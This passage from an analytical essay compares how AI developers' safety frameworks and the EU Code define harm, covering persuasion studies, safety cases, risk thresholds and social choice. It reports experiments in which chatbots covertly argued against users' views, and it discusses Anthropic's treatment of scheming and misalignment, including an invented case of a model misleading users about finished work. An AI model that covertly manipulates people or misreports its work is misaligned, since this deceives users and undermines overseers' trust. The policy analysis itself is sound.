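Five months later, Google DeepMind added the risk that OpenAI had removed. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation and described it as putting the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.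 The level therefore depends on severe harm as well as changed beliefs, but the framework does not define severe harm.

In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind still calls this level exploratory. It recommends the same protection against model theft as for its weapons and cyberattack levels, but argues against anything much more expensive because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI had also pointed to society's role, and if Mowshowitz guessed correctly, it too thought the harm was slow enough to remedy. The two companies may therefore have had similar expectations, which led Google DeepMind to recommend moderate security and OpenAI to leave persuasion out.

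According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice includes manipulation among four risks that companies must always assess. Its inclusion was still uncertain in April 2025, when some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. The Code treats such abilities as a risk because they could undermine democracy and fundamental rights, so manipulation can count as harmful without causing deaths or financial losses.

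The Code's glossary defines "deception" but not "distortion", so it is unclear whether a true argument can count as distorting someone's beliefs. EPD (2025), a European network of pro-democracy organisations, called the wording abstract and asked for the Code to list concrete threats to elections, such as deepfake messages and synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting. Companies could test for these more easily, and almost everyone would agree that they are harmful. But such a list would not help with the harder case of a model that argues openly, honestly and extremely well.

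The laws in California and New York don't cover manipulation as such, and a manipulated election would not normally meet their definition of catastrophic risk.

### A partial return

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote partly to comply with the EU Code. OpenAI borrows the Code's phrase about strategic distortion but applies it only to behaviour, not beliefs. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework describes three tiers of ability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation.

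When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework did not cover persuasion at the time, so OpenAI was treating manipulation as a severe risk for legal purposes while leaving it out of its main policy. The company presumably had the same forecast in both cases, so the difference between the two documents probably comes from the law they had to satisfy.

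### One forecast for everyone

The fixed-probability test can be applied to the other frameworks with a hypothetical referendum. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, 4 million of whom use the same chatbot. Somebody makes the chatbot argue covertly for one side, which persuades 1 percent of its users to switch to that side. These 40,000 switches change the margin by 80,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The side that would have lost by 50,000 votes wins by 30,000, without anyone being hurt or the economy being affected.

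Even if a referendum were certain to be stolen through hidden influence on voters, this would not be severe harm under OpenAI's main framework, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It would fit the EU Code's definition well, since it involves hidden influence on a large population in a democratic vote. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a stolen referendum is severe harm. The forecast is the same in all three cases, so the answers differ because of what each document counts as severe harm.

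The answers could change if the forecast included later events. If the winning side then started a war that killed thousands of people, the war would pass OpenAI's threshold. People might disagree about how likely the war was, which is a dispute about probability. They might also disagree about whether an AI company should be held responsible for deaths that depend on so many later decisions by other people, and a better forecast would not settle that.

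### How persuasive are the models?

Experiments can show whether a shift of 1 percent is realistic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers shifted opinion by 6.9 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13.

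The debaters hardly improved after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. Making the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters removed its advantage and cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims tended to persuade people more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were wrong.

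In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

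Participants in these experiments had agreed to spend time in a conversation, which most people don't do with a political chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic case. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American registered voters used normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

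The researchers estimated that eight weeks of covert argument would have moved a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation would have moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, found a very small effect that was just statistically significant. The 21-point estimate may also overstate the lasting difference, because the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that much of such a shift would disappear.

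Covert persuasion did poorly partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even the people who saw a mention changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. The covert passages typically totaled 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

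Velez and colleagues chose a policy that few Americans have firm opinions about, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they only changed the chatbot's instructions, and a determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive. They note that even a small effect could matter in a close election, as it does in the invented referendum.

These findings bear on several of OpenAI's criteria. In 2021, probably nobody could have bought an AI that beat champion debaters at almost no cost per conversation. Evaluators can measure this ability before release, but Velez and colleagues' results suggest that such a test can greatly overstate the effect in ordinary use, which supports the anonymous researcher's doubts about testing. The fading suggests that changes of opinion are usually reversible, though a government they help elect can stay in office for years after voters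 return to their old views. Mowshowitz is concerned about models far more persuasive than these, which the experiments didn't test.

### When is a changed opinion a harm?

The Save the Children experiment shows why a measure of persuasion is not a measure of harm. The AI was very good at changing what people did, but few would say it harmed them by getting them to give a few more pence to charity. People disagree about what would make persuasion harmful.

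Some people judge persuasion only by its consequences, so they count a changed opinion as harmful only if it leads to something bad, such as buying a bad investment or refusing a useful medicine. This works less well in politics, where people disagree about which consequences are bad. If a chatbot influenced a referendum, supporters of the winning side might accept every fact about what it did and still conclude that its influence was good for the country.

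Others object to the way a manipulator changes minds, whatever the outcome. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but perverts how they make decisions. Another philosopher, Robert Noggle, thinks manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulators' own standards, for example by making someone more frightened than the facts justify. On accounts like these, manipulation violates a person's autonomy, the ability to live by one's own reasoning, even if the person ends up better off, while honest argument respects autonomy however effective it is.

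It is unclear which of these Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was doing. Someone who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes has plenty to reason with but no time to check it. If all the claims are true, a defender could say that the AI informed the reader, and a critic could say that it overwhelmed them. Measuring the number and accuracy of the claims would not show who was right.

A third view is that manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study technology and ethics, define manipulation as covert influence on a person's decisions. By this definition, Velez and colleagues' 1-point treatment was manipulation, but their more effective 21-point treatment was not. Critics point out that people can also manipulate each other openly, for instance by making a friend feel guilty. Still, secrecy matters when the persuader has an interest in the result,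 because users can't make allowances for a chatbot's secret instructions the way readers can for an article they know is an advertisement.

Persuasion also raises a concern about power, even when it is open and truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Newspaper owners have long had a similar power, and many democracies tolerate it, so anyone who wants stricter rules for AI needs to explain what is different. The most likely answer is scale, because one company can hold millions of separate conversations at once.

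The table shows how these views apply to three cases.

| Is it a harm? | Consequences | Reasoning | Secrecy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot openly changes a voter's mind with true arguments | Only if the result is bad | No | No | If one company does it to millions |
| A chatbot does the same under secret instructions | Only if the result is bad | Disputed | Yes | If one company does it to millions |
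| A chatbot openly frightens a patient into taking a medicine he needs | No | Yes | No | No |

Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) combines the first two views. It describes beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. The frightened patient fits neither description, because a bad method leads to a good choice. Neither does a pensioner who makes a terrible investment after hearing only carefully selected true facts about it.

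King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered areas such as investments and dietary supplements, and measured how often models used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or choices. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the models influenced people least on health topics. This is useful evidence about what models can do, although it comes from a laboratory. But the researchers had to decide which tactics were manipulative before they could count them.

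### Which policy should deal with it?

OpenAI regards political manipulation as harmful, since it forbids people to use its products for it. Much of its disagreement with Google DeepMind is about which policy should deal with the problem. When a Google model reaches the manipulation level, the company must make a safety case before releasing it widely. OpenAI's main approach is to release the model and then look for people who break the rules. This can work only if monitors spot and stop a campaign before it succeeds, so the choice between the two approaches depends partly on facts that neither company has established.

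Whether existing rules address manipulation also depends on who is doing it. Usage rules can stop a customer from running an influence operation, but in Velez and colleagues' experiment the hidden instruction came from the people who ran the chatbot. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap, because it defines misuse as the work of "threat actors", which would not naturally include Google. OpenAI's Model Spec applies to the models themselves, but OpenAI can rewrite it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect manipulation by asking a company's chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether the answers had become more political.

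Mowshowitz's dispute with OpenAI is mainly about probability. He expects future models to become so persuasive that people may be unable to respond, and tests of stronger models could make that look more or less likely. OpenAI's main framework and the EU Code differ mostly over what counts as harm, since the Code includes damage to democracy while the framework counts only casualties and economic damage. If another experiment found that covert persuasion moved votes by 20 points instead of 1, the risk under the Code would be much greater. OpenAI could still consistently leave persuasion out of its framework unless it expected enough casualties or economic damage to meet its definition of severe harm.

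## What does an AI safety case assume about harm?

A safety case, like the one Google DeepMind must make for a model at its manipulation level, starts from a top-level claim, the conclusion the developer wants others to accept. Its scope states which products, users and period that claim covers. Supporting claims break the top-level claim into smaller statements that are easier to check, and evidence such as test results backs each of them. The table shows a short, invented safety case.

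| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Releasing the model will not significantly raise the chance of an attack that kills 50 or more people |
| Scope | The company's own products, for 12 months after release |
| First supporting claim | The model cannot give an amateur expert-level help with a weapon |
| Second supporting claim | People who try to get around the safeguards usually fail |
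| Evidence | Trials with amateurs and experts; records of attempts to defeat the safeguards |

The supporting claims and the evidence are about what the model can do and what people will do with it. The top-level claim also depends on a choice about what matters, because the company had to decide that attacks and deaths were the harms to assess before it knew which tests to run. The assessor who opposed a release because of 200,000 layoffs could accept every line of this case and still oppose the release. He would agree that the evidence supports the claim about attacks, but not that the model is therefore safe to release.

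Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the people who approve a release should have to show that they understand the safety argument and can also explain the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why they framed the decision as they did. The last requirement is the most useful here, because a decision-maker who has to defend the framing must explain why it includes some harms and excludes others.

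They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They examined only harm from an agent that schemes against its users, partly because Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on scheming they could adapt. That was sensible for a trial, but a real company shouldn't choose which harms to examine based on which safety cases already exist.

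### Expected harm, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind about misalignment, which roughly means an AI system acting in ways that its developer and users would reject. The argument has eight main claims, including that expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

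Mowshowitz sets out the reasoning in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides the risk into three sources: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each source it considers the probability that the misalignment occurs (P), the harm to expect if it does (H), and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents (U):

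risk = P₁H₁U₁ + P₂H₂U₂ + P₃H₃U₃

Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Even with perfect measurements, the total would depend on which harms H includes. Suppose a model is certain to mislead some users about whether it has finished their work. This would cost them $200 million a year if nobody caught it, but people catch half of the cases. This source contributes 1 × $200 million × 0.5, or $100 million, if H covers every loss, and nothing if H covers only catastrophes. Anthropic counts only catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz agrees with its claim about known misalignment on that condition, but notes that it leaves out a lot of smaller harm.

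The definitions also depend on value judgments. Under Anthropic's definition, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable, fully informed person would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has published for its models. Engineers can't count misaligned computations without a view about ethics. Misalignment is "severe" only if it could contribute to one of eight listed pathways, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. Misalignment that could only lead to harm outside the list isn't severe by this definition, however bad the harm is.

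The argument also leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that the break-in at Hugging Face, and the failures at OpenAI that led up to it, mostly involved incidental harm and not a plan to cause damage. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital is just as badly off whether the agent was careless or hostile. Anthropic could still have good reasons to treat the two separately, for example if careless agents are less likely to cause a catastrophe or if a different team deals with them. But those reasons concern probability and the division of labour, and a reader who sees only the conclusion that risk is low may assume that it covers careless agents too.

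A change in wording can change whether a model crosses a threshold, without any new evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold. The revision may be an improvement, since a lack of experts could be what stops most weapons programmes, but that argument is about the threshold rather than the models.

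### What a numerical limit needs

A numerical limit would not remove this vagueness by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing harm. It divides the allowance as aircraft engineers do, with 1 in 20,000 for harm that somebody intends and 1 in 20,000 for harm without human malice. A company could not test a model against the second limit until the regulator had answered several questions about what "harm" means.

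The most obvious assumption is about how much harm counts. A chatbot whose advice contributes to 100 separate deaths a year is far over the limit if one death is enough, but may be well within it if the harm must be 50 deaths in one event. People can learn almost nothing from the figure of 1 in 20,000 until they know which definition applies.

The regulator would also have to define malice. If an AI agent causes a fatal accident at a chemical plant, the accident belongs in the first group if a saboteur tricked the agent, and in the second if the agent misread an instruction. If an engineer had switched off a safety check to save time, the accident could fit either group, and a company close to one group's limit would have a motive to choose the other.

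The reason for setting separate limits on deaths from misuse and deaths from accidents also matters, and it can't be inferred from the numbers. If the regulator counts both kinds of death equally and split the allowance only because different teams work on them, a company could reasonably offer to exceed one limit slightly and stay further below the other. If the regulator thinks people are entitled to more protection from one kind of death, that trade would defeat the purpose of separate limits.

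Anthropic's estimates for novel biological and chemical weapons show how a probability depends on the harm it describes. As Mowshowitz reports them, each dangerous group has a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting to create a weapon far worse than COVID-19, each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures, and then the highest, gives

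0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

for each group per decade. With ten such groups, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks several of these figures are too low, and that Anthropic should not treat the top of the range as a cautious estimate when the inputs are so uncertain. That is a dispute about probability. But if Anthropic had asked about weapons that could kill 1,000 people, at least the chance of success would have been higher, and the final figure with it. Someone who thinks 1,000 deaths is already a catastrophe would need a different calculation, even if he accepted every number in this one.

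Barrett and colleagues call such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for idealisations that are not strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. They want authors to list these idealisations and defend each one. Measuring harm in deaths is one such simplification. It is probably true enough for a decision about nerve agents, where injuries and fear tend to rise with the number of deaths, but it would miss almost everything people disagree about in a decision about AI companions.

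### Where acceptance criteria come from

Under the usual standards, an organisation must decide how much risk it will accept before it looks for specific risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of this process. During planning, an organisation sets its objectives and risk criteria, and these choices affect which impacts it emphasises, whom it consults and how much risk it will accept. It later compares the risks it has found with those criteria. An organisation that leaves a harm out of its plan is therefore unlikely to have a criterion for it when it makes that comparison.

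Ziosi and colleagues had to choose a definition of risk. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. They gave priority to the Guide 51 definition because they think protecting life and physical integrity should be the main aim for frontier AI.

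This choice is reasonable for a safety review, since under the first definition a company might count lost sales as a risk and weigh them against injuries. But it narrows the subject. Ziosi and colleagues begin by including biased outputs that worsen inequality in their list of frontier AI risks, and a biased hiring model can worsen inequality without injuring anyone. A model that rejected every qualified woman could still meet one of the safety goals they quote as an example, "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

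The review sorts open problems into those where scientists lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should. A disagreement about which harms the criteria should cover does not fit easily into any of these, because neither scientific consensus nor better implementation would end it. Guide 51 makes the role of values explicit by defining tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Measuring whether a machine meets a limit does not establish what those values are.

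### Many deaths at once

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed one of the best-known criteria for large accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under this criterion, the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. California's AI law uses almost the same number of casualties to define catastrophic risk, but HSE also gives a probability, so an assessor can tell whether a site meets the criterion.

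HSE drew on what people had been prepared to tolerate around Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary, where there were several refineries and gas and chemical stores. It had separate limits for individuals, such as 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. The criterion for 50 deaths exists because a site can be fairly safe for each neighbour and still threaten a whole town.

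Frontier AI could cause accidents or attacks far larger than this, and one criterion for 50 deaths does not settle how to treat 5,000. One rule reduces the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths (N). Another reduces it by the square of that number, as Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have done. Starting from HSE's figure, both rules have the form

limit = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ

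where a is 1 for the proportional rule and 2 for the stricter one.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, a = 1 | Yearly limit, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 5 million or more | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

The rules differ by a factor of ten for 500 deaths and by a factor of 100,000 for five million. At five million deaths, no evidence about a new technology could show that it met either limit. The choice of a is mostly a value judgment. A supporter of the higher value can argue that a very large disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it overwhelms hospitals, destroys communities and leaves nobody to rebuild. A critic can answer that someone who dies alone in a road accident loses as much as someone who dies in an explosion,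 and that a government may save fewer people overall if it spends heavily to prevent rare disasters.

Anthropic's weapons estimate runs as high as 1 in 50 per decade, or about 1 in 500 per year, for an event worse than COVID-19. The yearly figure is ten times HSE's limit for 50 deaths, yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic rates the overall risk from biological weapons as low, though not negligible. The comparison is rough, since HSE was writing about single industrial sites, and much of the danger from weapons programmes would exist without AI. But it does show that "low" has no agreed meaning for harms of this size, so two people can accept the same estimate and disagree about whether the risk is low.

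### Absolute risk or added risk

A company may prefer to be judged on the danger it adds if much of the danger would exist anyway. Anthropic distinguishes absolute risk, which remains after a company's own precautions, from marginal risk, which takes into account the risks that other developers' models unavoidably pose. Its policy requires each Risk Report to analyse absolute risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry poses a high risk, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe its competitors' models, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to alert the public and bring about regulation.

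*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces how the comparison with competitors changed. In 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable, and turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the industry.

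Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 5 in 1,000 while a careful company stays in the market and 6 in 1,000 if it leaves, because its customers move to a worse rival. The company's marginal risk is then minus 1 in 1,000. It could truthfully claim that its presence makes people safer, though a critic could rightly object that its own model might still kill them.

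The first part of this dispute is about probability. Economists could study where customers go when a company withdraws a product, and historians could study whether a pause by one leading company has ever persuaded others to follow. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real, but that a pause would still have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. If they are right about the pause, the figure of 6 in 1,000 is too high.

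The other part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the numbers. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a keener scientist will take it and work faster, so George could slow the research by accepting. Some people think he should take the job because the result is better. Others think his own actions matter in a way that his failure to prevent someone else's does not. A safety case whose top-level claim concerns marginal risk assumes the first view, while one about absolute risk leaves room for the second.

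Williams and Freund also see a practical danger in marginal arguments, because a company that wants to proceed has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's own contribution is small.

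### Weighing risks against benefits

Every Risk Report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In its first report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. These included discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety techniques that other developers could copy, and advice to governments. Anthropic added that it might need to discuss benefits in more detail if risks rose.

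By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The list of benefits had also changed. In Mowshowitz's summary, it included Anthropic's delay in releasing a powerful model, its refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses, and its support for AI laws. The conclusion was the same. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the claims but thinks Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about them.

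Some of these benefits are easier to weigh against risk than others. If Anthropic's safety research makes other companies' models less dangerous, the benefit and the risk are both changes in the chance of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters can at least argue about which is larger. Time saved for a charity or a laboratory has to be converted into the same unit as the risk before the two can be compared. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives many examples of benefits but no way to convert them. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and security teams have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. These benefits are real, but a risk rating of "low" isn't a quantity that can be subtracted from them. When planners at the Tennessee Valley Authority appraised a dam, they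 at least expressed its benefits and costs in dollars, so critics could challenge the calculation.

Even people who measure harm in the same unit could still disagree about how to weigh it. Suppose a model saves 1,000 lives a year through better medicine and adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. If all deaths count equally, the model passes, because the expected loss is 100 lives a year, well below the 1,000 saved. If each death in a disaster of that size counts 20 times as much as a separate death, the weighted loss is 2,000 and the model fails. The people at risk may also get none of the benefit, since a pandemic would reach many who have never used a chatbot.

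Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next, then inform the board and the Trust. The Trust can demand an external review, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so for the August report.

Outsiders have nonetheless reviewed parts of the Risk Reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in its review of the February report that Anthropic had based its finding about automated research primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR had access to extensive private data for its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Jurkovic,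 Hua and Barnes (2026), also writing for METR, used only the report itself for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

These reviews are valuable checks on what the models can do and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Neither of the August reviews addressed the benefits. In its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to judge whether a report has enough information and sound reasoning, where they disagree with it, and whether its redactions are reasonable. It doesn't ask them to consider whether the right harms are on the list or whether the benefits outweigh them, although a reviewer could raise either as a disagreement. An external reviewer can therefore endorse Anthropic's estimate of the risk without endorsing its decision to accept that risk.

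### Putting ethics inside the case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, proposes that the safety case itself should cover these questions. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety alongside issues such as privacy and fairness, and acknowledges the trade-offs between them. An integrated case connects the social and ethical claims to the technical ones. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as requiring more evidence where the risk is greater.

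The proposal builds on earlier work by the same group, led by the philosopher Zoë Porter. The top-level claim in that work is that using a system for its intended purpose is ethically acceptable. The developer supports this by arguing that the system brings benefits, does not cause unjustified harm, respects people's autonomy, and distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. In the layoffs example, a company would have to say who gains when employers replace 200,000 office workers, and what happens to those workers, even after showing that an attack was unlikely. Covert persuasion would also count under the claim about autonomy, without any need to show that anybody had died.

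The main objection to including fairness claims in a safety case is that presenting them beside test results makes a political judgment look like a technical finding. A company might claim that its model distributes benefits and burdens fairly, citing a survey in which 70 percent of people found the effects acceptable. A reviewer can check whether the sample was large enough and the questions were neutral, but is not trained to judge whether 70 percent is enough. The other 30 percent may include nearly all the office workers. The company also has an incentive to describe its own product as fair.

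Habli and colleagues could answer that the same choice is harder to see in an ordinary safety case. Layoffs appear nowhere in the invented case about attacks, so a reader may not notice that the company decided to ignore them. People can at least dispute a doubtful claim about fairness. This is a good answer to someone who wants safety cases to stay purely technical, because Anthropic's definition of misalignment shows that they don't. It is less convincing as a defence of letting a developer certify its own product as ethically acceptable.

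The ethical claims are most useful for finding harms that the developer left out. A conditional case would be more honest for the final judgment. The developer would state which harms it counted, what limits it applied and whether its baseline was a world without the model, then claim only that the model meets those limits. It would also name who made these choices, leaving open whether they were the right people to make them. Safety engineers already record assumptions beside the claims that depend on them, so this would require little new notation. METR could then check the evidence, and the assessor who cares about layoffs could object to the list of harms without finding a fault in the tests.

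## What can be done when people disagree about what counts as harm?

A safety case can list the harms the developer counted, but somebody still has to decide whether the list is right. Since the eighteenth century, people have looked for a formula that would make such decisions easier by combining everyone's judgments into one answer. The best-known result is that no formula can work for every possible set of preferences.

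### Why no formula settles it

The company whose model somebody might use for covert mass persuasion can release the model, release it with political uses blocked, or hold it back for a year. Assessor A does not count covert persuasion as harm, but B does. Assessor C wants to hold the model back and likes blocking least, because she thinks a partial restriction would give people false confidence.

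| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Block political uses | Hold back |
| B | Block political uses | Hold back | Release |
| C | Hold back | Release | Block political uses |

If they vote on two options at a time, release beats blocking, blocking beats holding back, and holding back beats release, each by two votes to one. Whatever the company does, two of the three would prefer a different option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

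Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), any method of combining rankings of three or more options must do at least one of the following: fail to give a consistent order for some sets of rankings, override a preference that everybody shares, let one person dictate the result, or let people's views of a third option affect the order of two others.

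In a simple points system, a person's view of a third option can change how the other two rank. Suppose only A and B take part, and each gives two points to a first choice and one to a second. Blocking gets three points and release gets two, with B ranking release third, below holding the model back. If B now moves release up to second place, blocking and release tie at three points, although neither person has changed their mind about which of the two is better. The system also gives B a reason to pretend that he dislikes release more than he does.

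Stirling relies on this theorem when he calls it "deeply irrational" to aim for one combined measure of what society prefers. The theorem alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it covers only methods that use rankings. B's ranking doesn't show whether he minds covert persuasion slightly or a great deal. Arrow left out such information because he thought comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless.

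The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, arguing that someone ranking policies for a society may be justified in using comparable measures of people's welfare, and may even need them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. If the three assessors could agree on a common scale of severity, the company could add up their scores without running into Arrow's result. Stirling's conclusion therefore depends as much on his claim that nobody can make such comparisons as on the theorem. That claim is plausible for covert persuasion but much less plausible when comparing a broken leg with a bruise.

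Not every disagreement produces a cycle. If C stopped objecting to half-measures and ranked blocking second, blocking would beat each of the other options by two votes to one. The options would then lie on a line from the most open to the most cautious, and each person would like an option less the further it was from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that in such cases, if the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a consistent order, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

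Some critics go further and question Arrow's conditions. Lehtinen points out in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that the theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of its conditions is unreasonable. Even if they are all reasonable, a particular group may still find a good way to decide.

### Repeating the assessment

One practical method is to repeat the calculation with each person's severities, keeping the probabilities the same, and publish all the results. In the invented example below, the assessors also consider whether holding the model back would delay medical research. A, B and C all give an attack a severity of 100. A rates covert persuasion 0, and B and C rate it 5. A and B rate a year's delay to research 1, and C, who no longer objects to half-measures, rates it 0.

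| Option | Probability of attack | Probability of covert persuasion | Probability of delay | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Block political uses | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

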